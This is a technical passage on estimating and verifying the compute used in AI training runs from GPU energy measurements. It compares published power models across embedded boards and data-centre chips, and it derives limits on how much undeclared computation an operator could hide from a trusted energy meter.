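Software that adjusts the clock within each training step can also distort per-minute averages. Braga and colleagues built such a system, which slows individual GPUs when they would otherwise wait for others. If a chip is busiest when its clock is fastest, multiplying its average activity by its average clock gives too low a figure. For runs that used such software, the verifier should ask for some detailed logs that cover whole training steps.

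The correction gives a dishonest operator another way to lower the estimate. If the A100s in the Llama 3 test had run at 1,410 MHz but the operator had logged 1,170 MHz, a correct model would understate their power by about a third. The verifier can compare the logged clocks with the time each training step took, since the lower clock should have made the job 18% slower. This comparison would expose an operator who changed only the clocks, but not one who also altered the step times to match.

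## Moving from embedded boards to data-centre accelerators

Some of the most thorough tests of counter-based power models used small boards, with reported average power errors of about 7.5% on the AGX Xavier and 5% on the TX1. A verifier checking a training run on H100s, which are much larger chips, can reuse the fitting procedure and most of the equation's form, but not the fitted coefficients or the error rates.

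### Estimating operations on a Jetson Orin Nano

The small-board experiment closest to the verifier's problem took place in 2026 on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano board, which draws at most 25 watts at its default setting. It estimated training operations from energy:

operations = (E_net − e_mem · B − P_over · t) / e_op

- E_net is the energy the board's sensor recorded, minus what the board would have used while idle.
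- B is the amount of data moved between memory and the GPU, and e_mem is the energy cost per terabyte.
- P_over is the extra power the board draws whenever any job is running, and t is the job's duration.
- e_op is the energy per trillion operations.

Suppose a ten-minute job uses 9,000 joules above idle, of which memory traffic accounts for 1,500 and overhead for 600. That leaves 6,900 joules for arithmetic. At 10 joules per trillion operations, the job performed 690 trillion.

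The board shows how often its memory controller is active but not how many bytes it moves, so the researcher moved a known amount of data to work out a factor for converting controller activity to bytes. The researcher then fitted e_mem, P_over and e_op on jobs with known operation counts, which a software tool calculated from the sizes of the matrices.

The test jobs were 26 configurations of a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), trained on random tokens. The researcher discarded five that kept the GPU active less than 80% of the time, reasoning that real developers keep their chips busy. The researcher then split the other 21 at random 200 times, each time using 14 jobs for fitting and seven for testing. The average error was 4.5%, with almost no bias.

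In 59% of the splits, however, the estimate for at least one of the seven test jobs was off by more than 10%, so at least 8% of all test predictions were off by that much. A verifier usually has one job to check, so these errors matter more than the average error. The 200 splits also all draw on the same 21 jobs, which were run in one session on one board.

The experiment measured energy with a power sensor, so it is evidence that measured energy can indicate operations on that board, but it doesn't show that counters can replace the sensor. It used only 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), so it didn't test the estimate when the number format is unknown. It also didn't test deliberate attempts to distort the estimate. A dishonest operator could choose a workload unlike any of the 21 in the experiment, including one that keeps the GPU active less than 80% of the time.

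### What is different about a data-centre chip

An H100's 700-watt limit is 28 times the Nano's, but fitting the model again accounts for the difference in scale by producing larger coefficients. The power that doesn't depend on the work is harder to deal with. The Nano idles at 0.64 watts, less than 3% of its maximum, while *Wattchmen* reports that a V100 draws about 80 watts, or about 27% of its 300-watt limit, when it is active but has no work to do. An error in the model's constant term, which represents this power, therefore matters more on the larger chip.

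The Nano's GPU and main processor share memory that can move 102 gigabytes a second. An H100 has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, which can move about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Energy per bit depends on the type of memory, so a memory coefficient fitted on one type will be wrong for another. *TokenJoule* uses 13.1 picojoules per bit for the HBM on an A100 and 18.5 for GDDR7, which is used on graphics cards.

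The largest difference is in the arithmetic units. *TokenJoule* puts a 16-bit operation on an A100 at 0.70 picojoules in a tensor core and 12.97 in an ordinary core, more than 18 times as much. The Nano jobs used plain 32-bit arithmetic, which probably ran on the ordinary cores. Using their energy per operation to estimate the number of operations in a tensor-core training run would give a count that is far too low.

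The Nano's sensor can't separate the GPU's power from the main processor's because they share a power rail, and some data-centre sensors combine even more components. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) examined the sensors on two supercomputers. On AMD's MI250X, one reading covers both of the package's computing dies. On the MI300A, one reading covers the processor cores, the GPU and the memory. Two of the four MI300As in each server also share power rails with network cards, which adds about 30 watts to the server maker's readings for those chips. Unless the verifier subtracts this, the fit will attribute the network card's power to the accelerator.

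A single board has no links to other accelerators, but the chips in an eight-GPU server constantly exchange data. *TokenJoule* uses an input value of about 64 picojoules per byte for these transfers. The GPUs' sensors cover their end of each link but not the separate switch chips that connect the GPUs. The sum of the eight GPU readings is therefore less than the server's full accelerator-related power.

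Large chips also spend much of their training time close to their power limit. *PACER* (2026) describes language-model workloads on AMD's MI300X that swing between high- and low-power phases within microseconds, faster than the chip's power control can respond. The resulting short power peaks matter less for total energy than for the electrical supply, but they make brief calibration tests unreliable.

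Cooling affects energy use even when the chip and the program stay the same. *Wattchmen* reports that water-cooled V100s used 12% less energy on average than air-cooled ones across five benchmark programs.

### AccelWattch on someone else's V100

AccelWattch is the best-documented case of a power model that worked well on the hardware used to develop it and poorly elsewhere. In *AccelWattch* (2021), Kandiah, Peverelle and colleagues fitted the model to a Quadro GV100, a workstation card with Nvidia's Volta design. The model can take its activity data from a simulator, real performance counters or a mixture of the two. With real counters, its average power error was 7.5% on about 25 short GPU programs. The researchers took each measurement with the chip at 65 °C and locked the clock where they could.

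They also had to change the form of the equation. Older tools estimated constant power by extending a straight line to 0 MHz, as the TX1 study did at a fixed voltage. On Volta, voltage rises with the clock, and the straight line gave a negative constant power, which is impossible. Kandiah and colleagues assumed that voltage is proportional to frequency, which gives

P = a·f³ + b·f + c

and put the constant c at 32.5 watts. The cubic is only an approximation, since voltage on many chips stays flat at low clocks.

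A power model's coefficients can be badly wrong on newer hardware. GPUWattch's developers tuned it for the GTX 480, a card several generations older than the GV100. In a test on the GV100, which has a 250-watt limit, GPUWattch predicted 530 watts on average, and its average error was 219%.

AccelWattch did better on neighbouring generations. Kandiah and colleagues applied the simulator-driven version, without refitting it, to cards from the generations just before and after Volta. The average error was 11% on the Pascal card and 13% on the Turing card. They did adjust the Pascal estimate for that card's older manufacturing process, and multiplied the constant power by 1.7 for the Turing card.

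The *Wattchmen* team got the 32% error when it ran the published V100 model on air-cooled V100s at CloudLab, a research cluster. Those cards had a 300-watt limit instead of 250, a maximum clock of 1,530 MHz instead of 1,417, and half the memory. The team tried to recalibrate AccelWattch for a water-cooled system, but the fitting procedure didn't converge and assigned zero power to the data caches.

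AccelWattch's error was only 17% on water-cooled V100s, but this was luck. It predicted the same energy for both systems, and the water-cooled chips used less than those in the other system, which brought the measurements closer to the predictions.

Only part of the increase from 7.5% to 32% comes from the change of environment. The CloudLab test also measured error in energy instead of power and used different programs, and AccelWattch did especially badly on matrix multiplication, the main work in training. Even so, a verifier who downloads a published model for the right chip can't assume it will match its published accuracy.

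### Refitting the model on each chip

*Wattchmen* avoids AccelWattch's problem by taking new measurements on every target system. It uses 90 small test programs to find how much energy each of 90 instructions uses. Each program mostly repeats one instruction but also needs other instructions to control the loop or load data, so the method solves for all 90 energies together. The team ran each program for three minutes, long enough for power and temperature to settle, and repeated it five times.

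*Wattchmen* then estimates the energy of a new job in the same way as other instruction-table methods, except that it separates the idle GPU's power from the extra power needed to keep its units switched on. A profiler supplies the instruction counts and the cache hit rates, which show how far memory requests had to travel.

The method's average energy error was similar across three generations of data-centre chip (14% on the V100, 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100), but only because the team built a new energy table for each one. The 16 test workloads included matrix multiplications, small recurrent neural networks and scientific programs, but no large language model. Each ran on a single GPU, and the reference readings came from Nvidia's own sensors.

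The H100 result also shows that an old energy table can be incomplete for a new chip. None of the 90 programs tested the H100's new matrix instruction. Instructions with measured energies made up only 66% of those the workloads executed, and the error was 16%. Filling in missing energies with averages from similar instructions raised coverage to 92% and reduced the error to 12%.

Energy coefficients can be partly reused when the chip stays the same and only the cooling changes. The instruction energies measured on air-cooled and water-cooled V100s had an almost perfect linear relationship. Remeasuring a random 10% of the instructions on the water-cooled system and inferring the rest gave an average error of 13%, about the same as with the full table. A verifier with a good table for one H100 server may therefore need only a short recalibration for an H100 server with different cooling.

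Because it needs instruction counts, the verifier could use this method only on steps that the operator agrees to profile or rerun.

### Models that predict activity instead of reading it

Several recent power models for AI workloads don't use performance counters from the job. They were built for planning, before the job has run and produced any counter readings.

*EnergAIzer* uses the sizes of the matrices to predict how the software will divide them into tiles. It then calculates how much data must move and how busy each unit will be, and puts those activity levels into the αCV²f formula. Its coefficients come from more than 9,000 measured operations on A100 and A10 GPUs. The average power error was about 8% on both chips at a fixed clock speed, and 6–9% on the A100 across clock speeds from 510 to 1,410 MHz.

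The model also predicted power on chips that contributed nothing to the fit:

- 9.1% error on a larger version of the A100, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a 400-watt limit
- 6.7% on the H100
- 12.7% on the L40S

The H100 figure is the best evidence that coefficients can be reused across GPU generations. *EnergAIzer* assumes that the energy per operation and per bit stays the same across chips. The H100 and A100 both use HBM memory, which may help explain why the assumption worked for the H100. The L40S uses GDDR6 memory, which probably explains its larger error. The test workloads ran on one GPU, and the largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters.

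*EnergAIzer* also reports that two matrix multiplications with the same number of work blocks drew 197 and 236 watts, because one read more of its data from the cache and less from main memory. A model that treats all memory traffic alike would predict the same power for both.

*TokenJoule* estimates energy by multiplying predicted activity by published energy figures for each part of the chip, without fitting anything to measured AI workloads. Its average energy error was 4.4% across 43 training runs on a single A100 and 3.0% across 27 runs on two to eight A100s. On an H100, its developers checked the activity predictions but not the energy estimates. The error was 9.5% on 81 inference runs published by another team, compared with 3.4–6.8% for inference on the developers' own machines.

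Enskat and Wiesner used only MFU. For each of their six GPUs, they fitted a straight line:

P = a + b · MFU

A straight line worked on every chip, with average errors from 3.5% to 13.7%, but the slope from one chip could not be used on another. The slope b was 4.49 watts per percentage point of MFU on the A100 and 1.21 on AMD's MI210, so raising MFU by 28 points would add about 126 watts on the A100 and 34 on the MI210. MFU is a share of each chip's own peak, so the same percentage means different amounts of arithmetic on different chips.

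Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of sequences per step) cut the error to about 1%. Enskat and Wiesner measured that error on the same data they used for the fit, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new jobs. Their lowest error with a single line was 3.5%, on the L4. The L4's average power was 63 watts with one sequence per step and 70 watts with 128, so guessing 66 watts every time would have been nearly as accurate.

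| Model | Where the activity data comes from | Chips tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandiah and colleagues | Counters, simulation or both | GV100 | 7.5% with counters (power) |
| The same model in the *Wattchmen* test | AccelWattch's published V100 model | Air-cooled V100 | 32% (energy) |
| *Wattchmen* | Profiled instruction counts and cache hit rates | V100, A100, H100 | 14%, 11%, 12% (energy) |
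| *EnergAIzer* | Predicted from matrix sizes | A100, H100, L40S | 6–9%, 6.7%, 12.7% (power) |
| *TokenJoule* | Predicted from the model and hardware | A100, training only | 3.0–4.4% (energy) |
| Enskat and Wiesner | MFU, calculated from throughput | Six GPUs | 3.5–13.7% (power) |

The bottom three rows can help a verifier choose the form of an equation, but they don't show how well a model would work with logged counters. The models in those rows also need a description of the job. If the operator supplies a false description, the model will accurately predict the energy of the described job, even though that job never ran.

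### Evidence from working clusters

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) provides a baseline that a counter-based model should beat. It estimates the energy of AI training on H100 servers without counters, by multiplying the training time by an average server power fitted to measured runs. On runs not used for fitting, the average energy error was 5.39%. Across the workloads tested, the error was 21.82% with the GPUs' rated power instead and 42.41% with the whole server's rated power.

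The error on runs used in the fit was 11.05%, about twice the error on new runs. Error is normally higher on new runs, so these may have been few or unusually easy. But the result suggests that ordinary training on H100s draws fairly predictable power. For such jobs, a counter-based model with a 12% error may be no better than a good average. Counters are more useful for unusual jobs, such as one that spends much of its time waiting for data.

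*A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of logs an operator might have. The data were activity metrics collected every ten seconds from 32,322 jobs running a materials-science program on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with A100 GPUs. The model predicted which of four power bands a job would fall into ten seconds later. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for averaging the last three power readings. Accuracy was 81–92% on four other scientific programs.

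Logging counters across a large cluster is feasible. But the most important input to the model was the latest power reading, so the accuracy figures don't apply to a verifier without power readings. A power band is also much less precise than an energy estimate.

### Differences between identical chips

Even two chips with the same part number behave differently. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing variations change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks.

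Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured how performance varied between GPUs in five large clusters. They tested more than 90% of the GPUs in each cluster and collected over 18,800 hours of data. Excluding outliers, the spread in performance relative to the median averaged 8% within a cluster and was 22% for one image-recognition training job. The differences persisted across days and times of day.

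On the Longhorn cluster, 416 V100 GPUs ran the same matrix multiplication at 1,300–1,440 MHz, below their maximum clock of 1,530 MHz. Most drew close to their 300-watt limit, but some drew only about 250 watts. On other clusters, water or oil cooling narrowed the temperature range but didn't reduce the variation in power or performance.

Differences in leakage current between chips of the same model can bias a counter-based estimate. Suppose two V100s both draw 300 watts on the same job, but one runs at 1,440 MHz and the other at 1,300 MHz because it leaks more current. A model fitted on the faster chip and scaled by frequency would predict about 271 watts for the slower one, which is 10% too low. For any chip held back by its power limit, as both are here, using the limit as the estimate avoids this error.

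Clock and temperature logs can't explain every difference in power between chips. On Summit, the largest cluster in their study at 27,648 GPUs, Sinha and colleagues found chips whose clocks and temperatures didn't explain their unusual power draw. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* also found variation among newer chips, the H100 and H200. *PACER* cites earlier studies with the same pattern.

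For a large run, the main risk is choosing an unusual reference device. Differences between chips mostly average out across 8,000 of them, but if the chips used for calibration are unusual, every prediction will be skewed. If chips doing identical work had a standard deviation of 5% in power, a single reference chip would typically be 5% away from the fleet average, while the average of eight would typically be within about 1.8%. This is another reason to calibrate on a full eight-GPU server, and preferably on more than one, since chips in the same server may come from the same production batch.

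### Blackwell, TPUs and training across many servers

Tests on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, cover power and performance separately. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured board power on the B200 and B300. The B300 drew 36–53% of its 1,100-watt limit on some image-recognition workloads and 95–97% on a large vision transformer. Assuming that it always draws the full 1,100 watts would therefore overstate energy by a factor of two or three for some jobs and be almost right for others.

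One study found that two B300 servers with identical chips differed by a factor of 2.1 in the time a language model took to begin its answer, solely because one ran a development version of the serving software. The verifier should calibrate with the same software versions the operator used.

*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) predicts running time on the Blackwell B200 with an average error of 1.31% on 21 small test programs. The model needed new terms for features that older chips lack, including a dedicated memory for the tensor cores. The paper leaves power and energy to future work. A power model for Blackwell may need similar terms, in which case refitting an H100 formula wouldn't be enough.

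None of these power-model tests covers TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for itself. Customers can rent TPUs but can't attach power meters to them, so calibrating a power model for TPUs would require Google's cooperation.

Evidence for runs across many servers is also limited. *TokenJoule*'s largest test used eight GPUs in one server, whereas the 8,000 H100s in the example fill 1,000 servers. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) does show how spreading a job over more GPUs changes its energy use. Training a weather model used 115.6 kilowatt-hours on four H100s and 145.3, or 26% more, on 16 H100s with the same total batch size.

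Most of the increase came from extra running time: total GPU-hours rose by 23%, while average power per GPU rose by only about 3%. A power model calibrated on four GPUs might have estimated the larger run's energy well if it used the actual running time. Scaling up the smaller run's energy by operation count would have underestimated the total by about a fifth.

### What a verifier can carry over

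For the example run, the verifier should fit a new model on one or more H100 servers and use its error on training jobs left out of the fit as the error allowance. Until those results are available, 10–15% is a reasonable allowance. It is wider than the 5–10% suggested for frequency correction alone because the operator's chips, cooling and network will differ from the reference server's. With a 15% allowance, the estimate of 3,500 megawatt-hours becomes a range of about 3,000 to 4,000.

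That allowance assumes the operator hasn't tampered with the telemetry. In all of these studies, the researchers ran the machines themselves or used genuine logs, so their error rates don't apply to an operator who alters the counters or designs a workload to make the model's estimates wrong.

| What might carry over | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting procedure | Yes, from boards to data-centre chips | *Wattchmen* had similar errors on three generations after refitting for each |
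| Weighted sum of activity rates | Mostly, with extra terms for new units and for links between chips | Enskat and Wiesner found a straight line usable on six GPUs, but the B200 timing model needed new terms |
| Coefficients from an embedded board | No | Tensor cores, memory and constant power all differ |
| Coefficients from another data-centre chip | Sometimes, if the memory type is similar | *EnergAIzer* had 6.7% error on the H100 but 12.7% on the L40S |
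| Coefficients from the same chip model elsewhere | Only after checking them on the new system | AccelWattch had 32% error on CloudLab's V100s |
| Published error rate | No | It depends on the programs, cooling, clocks and individual chips tested |
| Accuracy for training on thousands of GPUs | Unknown | *TokenJoule* tested training on at most eight |
| Accuracy against a dishonest operator | Unknown | No test included falsified counters or workloads designed to mislead |

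## Converting energy into operations and into a limit on hidden work

The verifier converts a power model's energy estimate into a number of operations by dividing it by the energy per operation. On a single A100, the energy per operation can vary about 25-fold depending on what the chip is computing.

### Why the clock cancels and the voltage stays

Kimpson and colleagues derive the energy per operation from the same approximation that underlies most power models:

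P = αCV²f + P_static

Suppose the chip completes N operations in every clock cycle. It then performs F = N · f operations per second, so f = F / N. Substituting for f gives

P = (αCV² / N) · F + P₀

P₀ is the power that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. It covers static power, idle circuits, cooling and input–output. The part in brackets is the energy per operation:

e = αCV² / N

The switching energy for a job does not depend on clock frequency, because a chip at half the clock speed draws half the switching power but takes twice as long. At 1.5 picojoules per operation, 10^15 operations take 1,500 joules, whether the chip takes five seconds or ten.

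The clock still affects energy per operation indirectly, because the formula includes voltage. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that voltage on Nvidia's B200 stays flat at lower clock speeds and then rises, as others had found on the A100. On the B200, voltage rises most steeply near the maximum clock, so energy per operation also increases most there.

A slow run also draws P₀ for longer. If P₀ is 80 watts, the five-second job uses 1,900 joules in total and the ten-second job uses 2,300. Dividing by the number of operations gives an average of 1.9 or 2.3 picojoules per operation, although one extra operation uses 1.5 picojoules in both cases, which is called the marginal energy. The average is the right figure for converting total energy into operations, and the marginal energy is the right figure for estimating how much additional work a chip could have done.

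### What changes the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues multiplied square matrices 2,048 wide on one A100. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, which they could calculate from the matrix size without a counter. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two arrangements of the data in memory and six kinds of input values. They read the energy from the chip's running total.

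| Factor | What they compared | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers up to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 13.5-fold |
| Operand values (the numbers being multiplied) | All zeros up to patterns in which neighbouring numbers differ in every bit | 1.88-fold |
| Data locality | Matrices that stay in the on-chip cache, or that the chip fetches from main memory each time | 1.04-fold |
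| Voltage | Not varied; assumed to move about 10% either side of 1 volt | About 1.5-fold |

Each of the three measured figures is the typical effect of changing one factor with the other two held fixed. Together they predict a 26.5-fold range. The measured range was 24.8-fold, from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on the values that used the most energy.

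Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation because wider numbers need more circuitry and the chip completes fewer operations on them per cycle. A verifier who can establish the format removes most of the uncertainty. For 16-bit arithmetic (fp16) alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

Most of the remaining twofold range comes from the operand values. A circuit uses energy when a bit changes, and the A100 has 3,456 double-precision multiply-add units with 192 input bits each, any of which can flip between cycles. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU* (2022) proposes that these flips are why computing with random matrices draws so much more power than computing with constant ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites similar work by Gregersen and colleagues, who changed the values, their order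 and the share of zeros, and saw power change by nearly 40% on an A100. Gregersen's group repeated some of the tests on an H100, a V100 and an RTX 6000.

Random numbers resembling real weights and activations fell near the top of Kimpson and colleagues' 16-bit range, and zeros produced the low end. An honest training run is therefore more likely to be in the upper half. The verifier can't assume this about a dishonest operator, because the operator chooses the numbers.

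The locality effect is small because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a bigger effect in work that spends most of its time moving data. Software also has some effect on energy use. Liu and colleagues ran one large 8-bit multiplication on a B200 with Nvidia's standard library and with their own program, which moves less data. Their program used about 5.5% less energy for the same arithmetic.

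In a test on the B200, using a single energy per operation to predict the energy of different programs gave an average error of 5.89% and a worst error of 25.14%, even though all the input values came from the same distribution.

### From gigawatt-hours to operations

For 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, the 16-bit range gives

10^25 × 1.10 pJ = 1.10 × 10^13 joules ≈ 3.1 GWh

10^25 × 2.19 pJ = 2.19 × 10^13 joules ≈ 6.1 GWh

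Suppose a trusted meter shows that the chips used 5 GWh, or 1.8 × 10^13 joules. Dividing by each end of the range gives between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is between these two figures, so the reading is compatible with a developer who stayed 18% below it and with one who exceeded it by 60%. If the verifier didn't know the number format, the same 5 GWh would be compatible with anything from 9 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^25 operations.

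These figures cover only matrix multiplication and only the chip's energy. A building's meter measures much more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU power while training the Olmo 3 language models on H100s. To estimate the data centre's energy, they multiplied the GPUs' energy by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and other IT equipment, and by 1.2 to include cooling and power distribution, for a combined factor of 2.09. By this estimate, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1,423 megawatt-hours, of which the GPUs used about 680.

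If the 5 GWh in the example were a building total with the same overheads, the chips would have used 2.4 GWh. The range would be 3.9 × 10^24 to 7.8 × 10^24 operations, entirely below the threshold.

The 1.74 is an estimate and won't fit every site, so the verifier should ask for the site's own figures. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, found that eight-GPU H100 servers averaged at most 76% of their 10.2-kilowatt rating, or about 7.8 kilowatts. The eight GPUs can draw at most 5.6 kilowatts together, so the rest of the server took at least 28% of the power at that load.

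Even when the energy total covers only the chips, energy per operation still differs between a matrix multiplication and a training run. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter language model trained on GH200 modules. Training took an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 operations and 5 GWh, or 2.7 picojoules per operation. A verifier who applied the A100 range to those 5 GWh would conclude that the run took at least 8.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22% too many.

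One possible reason is that the 5 GWh estimate assumes an average of 560 watts per module, which nobody measured, and each module contains a main processor as well as a GPU. Another is that it assumes 90 days on 4,096 modules, including an allowance for overheads. The main run logged only about 6 million GPU-hours, which at 560 watts comes to 3.4 GWh and 1.8 picojoules per operation. Even for this well-documented run, using the full 90 days instead of the logged hours raises the energy estimate by about half.

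At the other extreme, a chip that repeats a single matrix instruction uses very little energy per operation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports efficiencies equivalent to 0.56 picojoules per operation on an A100 and 0.38 on an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| What the chip ran | Chip and format | Energy per operation (pJ) |
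|---|---|---|
| One matrix instruction, repeated | A100, 16-bit | 0.56 |
| One matrix instruction, repeated | H800, 16-bit | 0.38 |
| Matrix multiplications | A100, 16-bit | 1.10–2.19 |
| One large matrix multiplication | B200, 8-bit | 0.35–0.37 |
| A full training run, with assumed power | GH200 | 1.8–2.7 |

The two instruction figures suggest that an H100 needs about a third less energy per operation than an A100. Using the A100 range for an H100 run would therefore underestimate the number of operations. The verifier should measure a range on the reference device, using real training steps in the declared format.

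### The limit on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues turn the spread in energy per operation into a limit on hidden work. Their verifier has a trusted power meter and accepts that the operator ran the declared amount of computation in the declared number format. The limit is how much more the operator could have run without the energy total looking too high.

The limit on hidden work is a number called β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the energy total, divided by the machine's capacity, which is the most it could compute in the declared format over the same period. A β of 0.5 means that the undeclared work could be as much as half of that capacity.

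Two things limit the undeclared work, and the energy limit follows from three steps:

1. An honest run could use as much as D · e_high plus the highest plausible overhead, where D is the number of declared operations. The verifier can't raise an alarm below that total.
2. The declared work may really have used only D · e_low plus the lowest plausible overhead.
3. The difference is energy that the verifier can't account for. Dividing it by e_hidden, the least energy an extra operation could use, gives the largest number of hidden operations.

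As a formula:

hidden operations ≤ [D · (e_high − e_low) + ΔE₀] / e_hidden

ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about overhead energy. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 in several states, from cold to just after heavy work. After allowing 5% for sensor error, they put its overhead at 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts.

For e_hidden they needed the marginal energy of extra work, because a chip that is already switched on draws its overhead power whether or not it does that work. They added different amounts of multiplication to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how much the energy rose with the amount added. Multiplying zeros as 8-bit integers took the least extra energy, and they used 0.51 picojoules as a cautious lower limit.

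One A100 running at its 16-bit peak for a day could perform 2.7 × 10^19 operations. If the operator declares 42% of that, or 1.13 × 10^19, the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation leaves 12.3 million joules unexplained, and the overhead band leaves another 3.6 million. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the total is enough energy for 3.1 × 10^19 hidden operations, or 1.16 times the A100's daily peak capacity.

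The capacity limit comes from the time available for hidden work, which is at most 58% of the day because the declared work occupies at least 42%. An A100's peak rate for 8-bit integers is twice its 16-bit rate, so hidden work could use up to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity. β can exceed 1 because it is measured in units of 16-bit capacity and the hidden work may use a faster format.

Hidden work needs both energy and time, so the smaller limit governs:

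| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work leaves more energy unexplained but less machine time for hidden work. The two limits meet when declared work runs at 42% of peak, which is the worst case for the verifier. Real training runs operate close to this level, including the 8,000-chip example, which runs at 40%.

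A trusted meter, together with a check on the format of the declared work, limits undeclared computation to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. Kimpson and colleagues also showed on real hardware that undeclared work worth at least 0.41 times capacity can pass the energy test. The true worst case for their set-up is between these two figures. The 1.16 figure uses published peak speeds for the capacity limit, and it falls to 0.91 with the speeds their own programs reached.

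### What else the verifier could find out

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added knowledge or restriction | Condition | β |
|---|---|---|
| Meter, with the declared format checked | The declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| Clock and data locality observed | Needs a trusted source for both | Not calculated |
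| Declared work re-run by the verifier | Results carry over to the operator's chips to within 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work limited to a realistic type | It costs at least as much as two transformer workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| Overhead limited to that of a busy chip | The chip was working throughout, so it was never cold | 0.059 |

The verifier can replace the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a measurement by re-running the declared work on its own hardware. It uses the operator's actual data, so the operand values are known, but the two sets of hardware may still differ. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three other A100s of the same model and found agreement to within 2–3%, but the 0.05 picojoules they use for the hardware difference is an assumption. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, their allowance for chips from different vendors, β would be 0.54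 instead of 0.34.

Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the clock frequency at which the operator's chips ran. The measurement gives the energy per operation at the verifier's own voltage. If the operator's clock frequency is unknown, so is the voltage, and the energy used for the same work could differ by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. If an operation uses 2.19 picojoules at the highest voltage and 1.46 at the lowest, the gap is 0.73 picojoules, about 15 times the 0.05 that the method assumes, and β returns to about 1. The verifier would then have repeated the whole computation and learned little more than from checking the number format.

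Clock logs won't solve this, because they come from the operator. Kimpson and colleagues name three sources that a verifier might trust: readings signed by the chip, clocks that the facility locks by policy, and an antenna beside the rack that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None is ready to use, and the researchers couldn't vary the clock in their own tests. They therefore give no figure for the second row, which every figure below it depends on.

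The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator would want to hide useful work. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy per extra operation but produces nothing of value. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. In the two configurations they tried, each extra operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. A verifier who relies on 0.071 has to show that the hidden work couldn't have used less energy per operation.

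The final step removes cold chips from the overhead band, which narrows it from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. About two-thirds of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from overhead. A trusted reading of the overhead would reduce β to about 0.030.

A verifier might instead assume that any hidden work used 16-bit arithmetic, reasoning that nobody would train a leading model in 8-bit integers. This assumption lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-running, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running. The argument is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for an H100, because developers do train in 8-bit floating point on H100s.

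Even with the lowest figure in the table, 0.059, the verifier couldn't rule out that the developer in the 8,000-chip example had crossed the threshold. If the A100 results applied to those chips, 0.059 of their 2.3 × 10^25 capacity would be 1.3 × 10^24 hidden operations, and the declared total is only 10^24 below the threshold. At the run's actual utilisation, the amount would be about 1.1 × 10^24, which is still just enough to cross it. The method would work much better for a developer who declared half the threshold.

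### How far the A100 result carries

All the measurements come from one GPU model in one cluster, with one driver version. The formula applies to any chip, but a verifier would need new measurements for an H100 or a B200.

Some of the limitations mean that 1.16 could be too low. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't lock the clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz during the main tests. An operator who controls the clock could widen the range for declared work and might reduce the energy hidden work needs. The researchers also read energy from the chip's own sensor. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the sensor on this model, and they borrowed a 5% tolerance from the documentation for much older cards. A meter on the power supply would have its own error and also record conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the overhead band.

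However, 1.16 may overstate what an operator could hide. The calculation assumes the lowest energy per operation for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy per operation for hidden work, and real runs may be unable to achieve all three at once.

The analysis covers a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues leave open the case of a data centre, where the operator decides how to divide declared work among thousands of chips that share power and cooling. Multiplying the one-chip figure by 8,000, as above, gives only a sense of scale.

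They also use only the total energy and ignore how power changes over time. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, so a detailed power trace probably limits the amount of hidden work further. In separate work, Kimpson and colleagues address whether such a trace shows that a chip was training at all.

### Why an estimate from counters does worse

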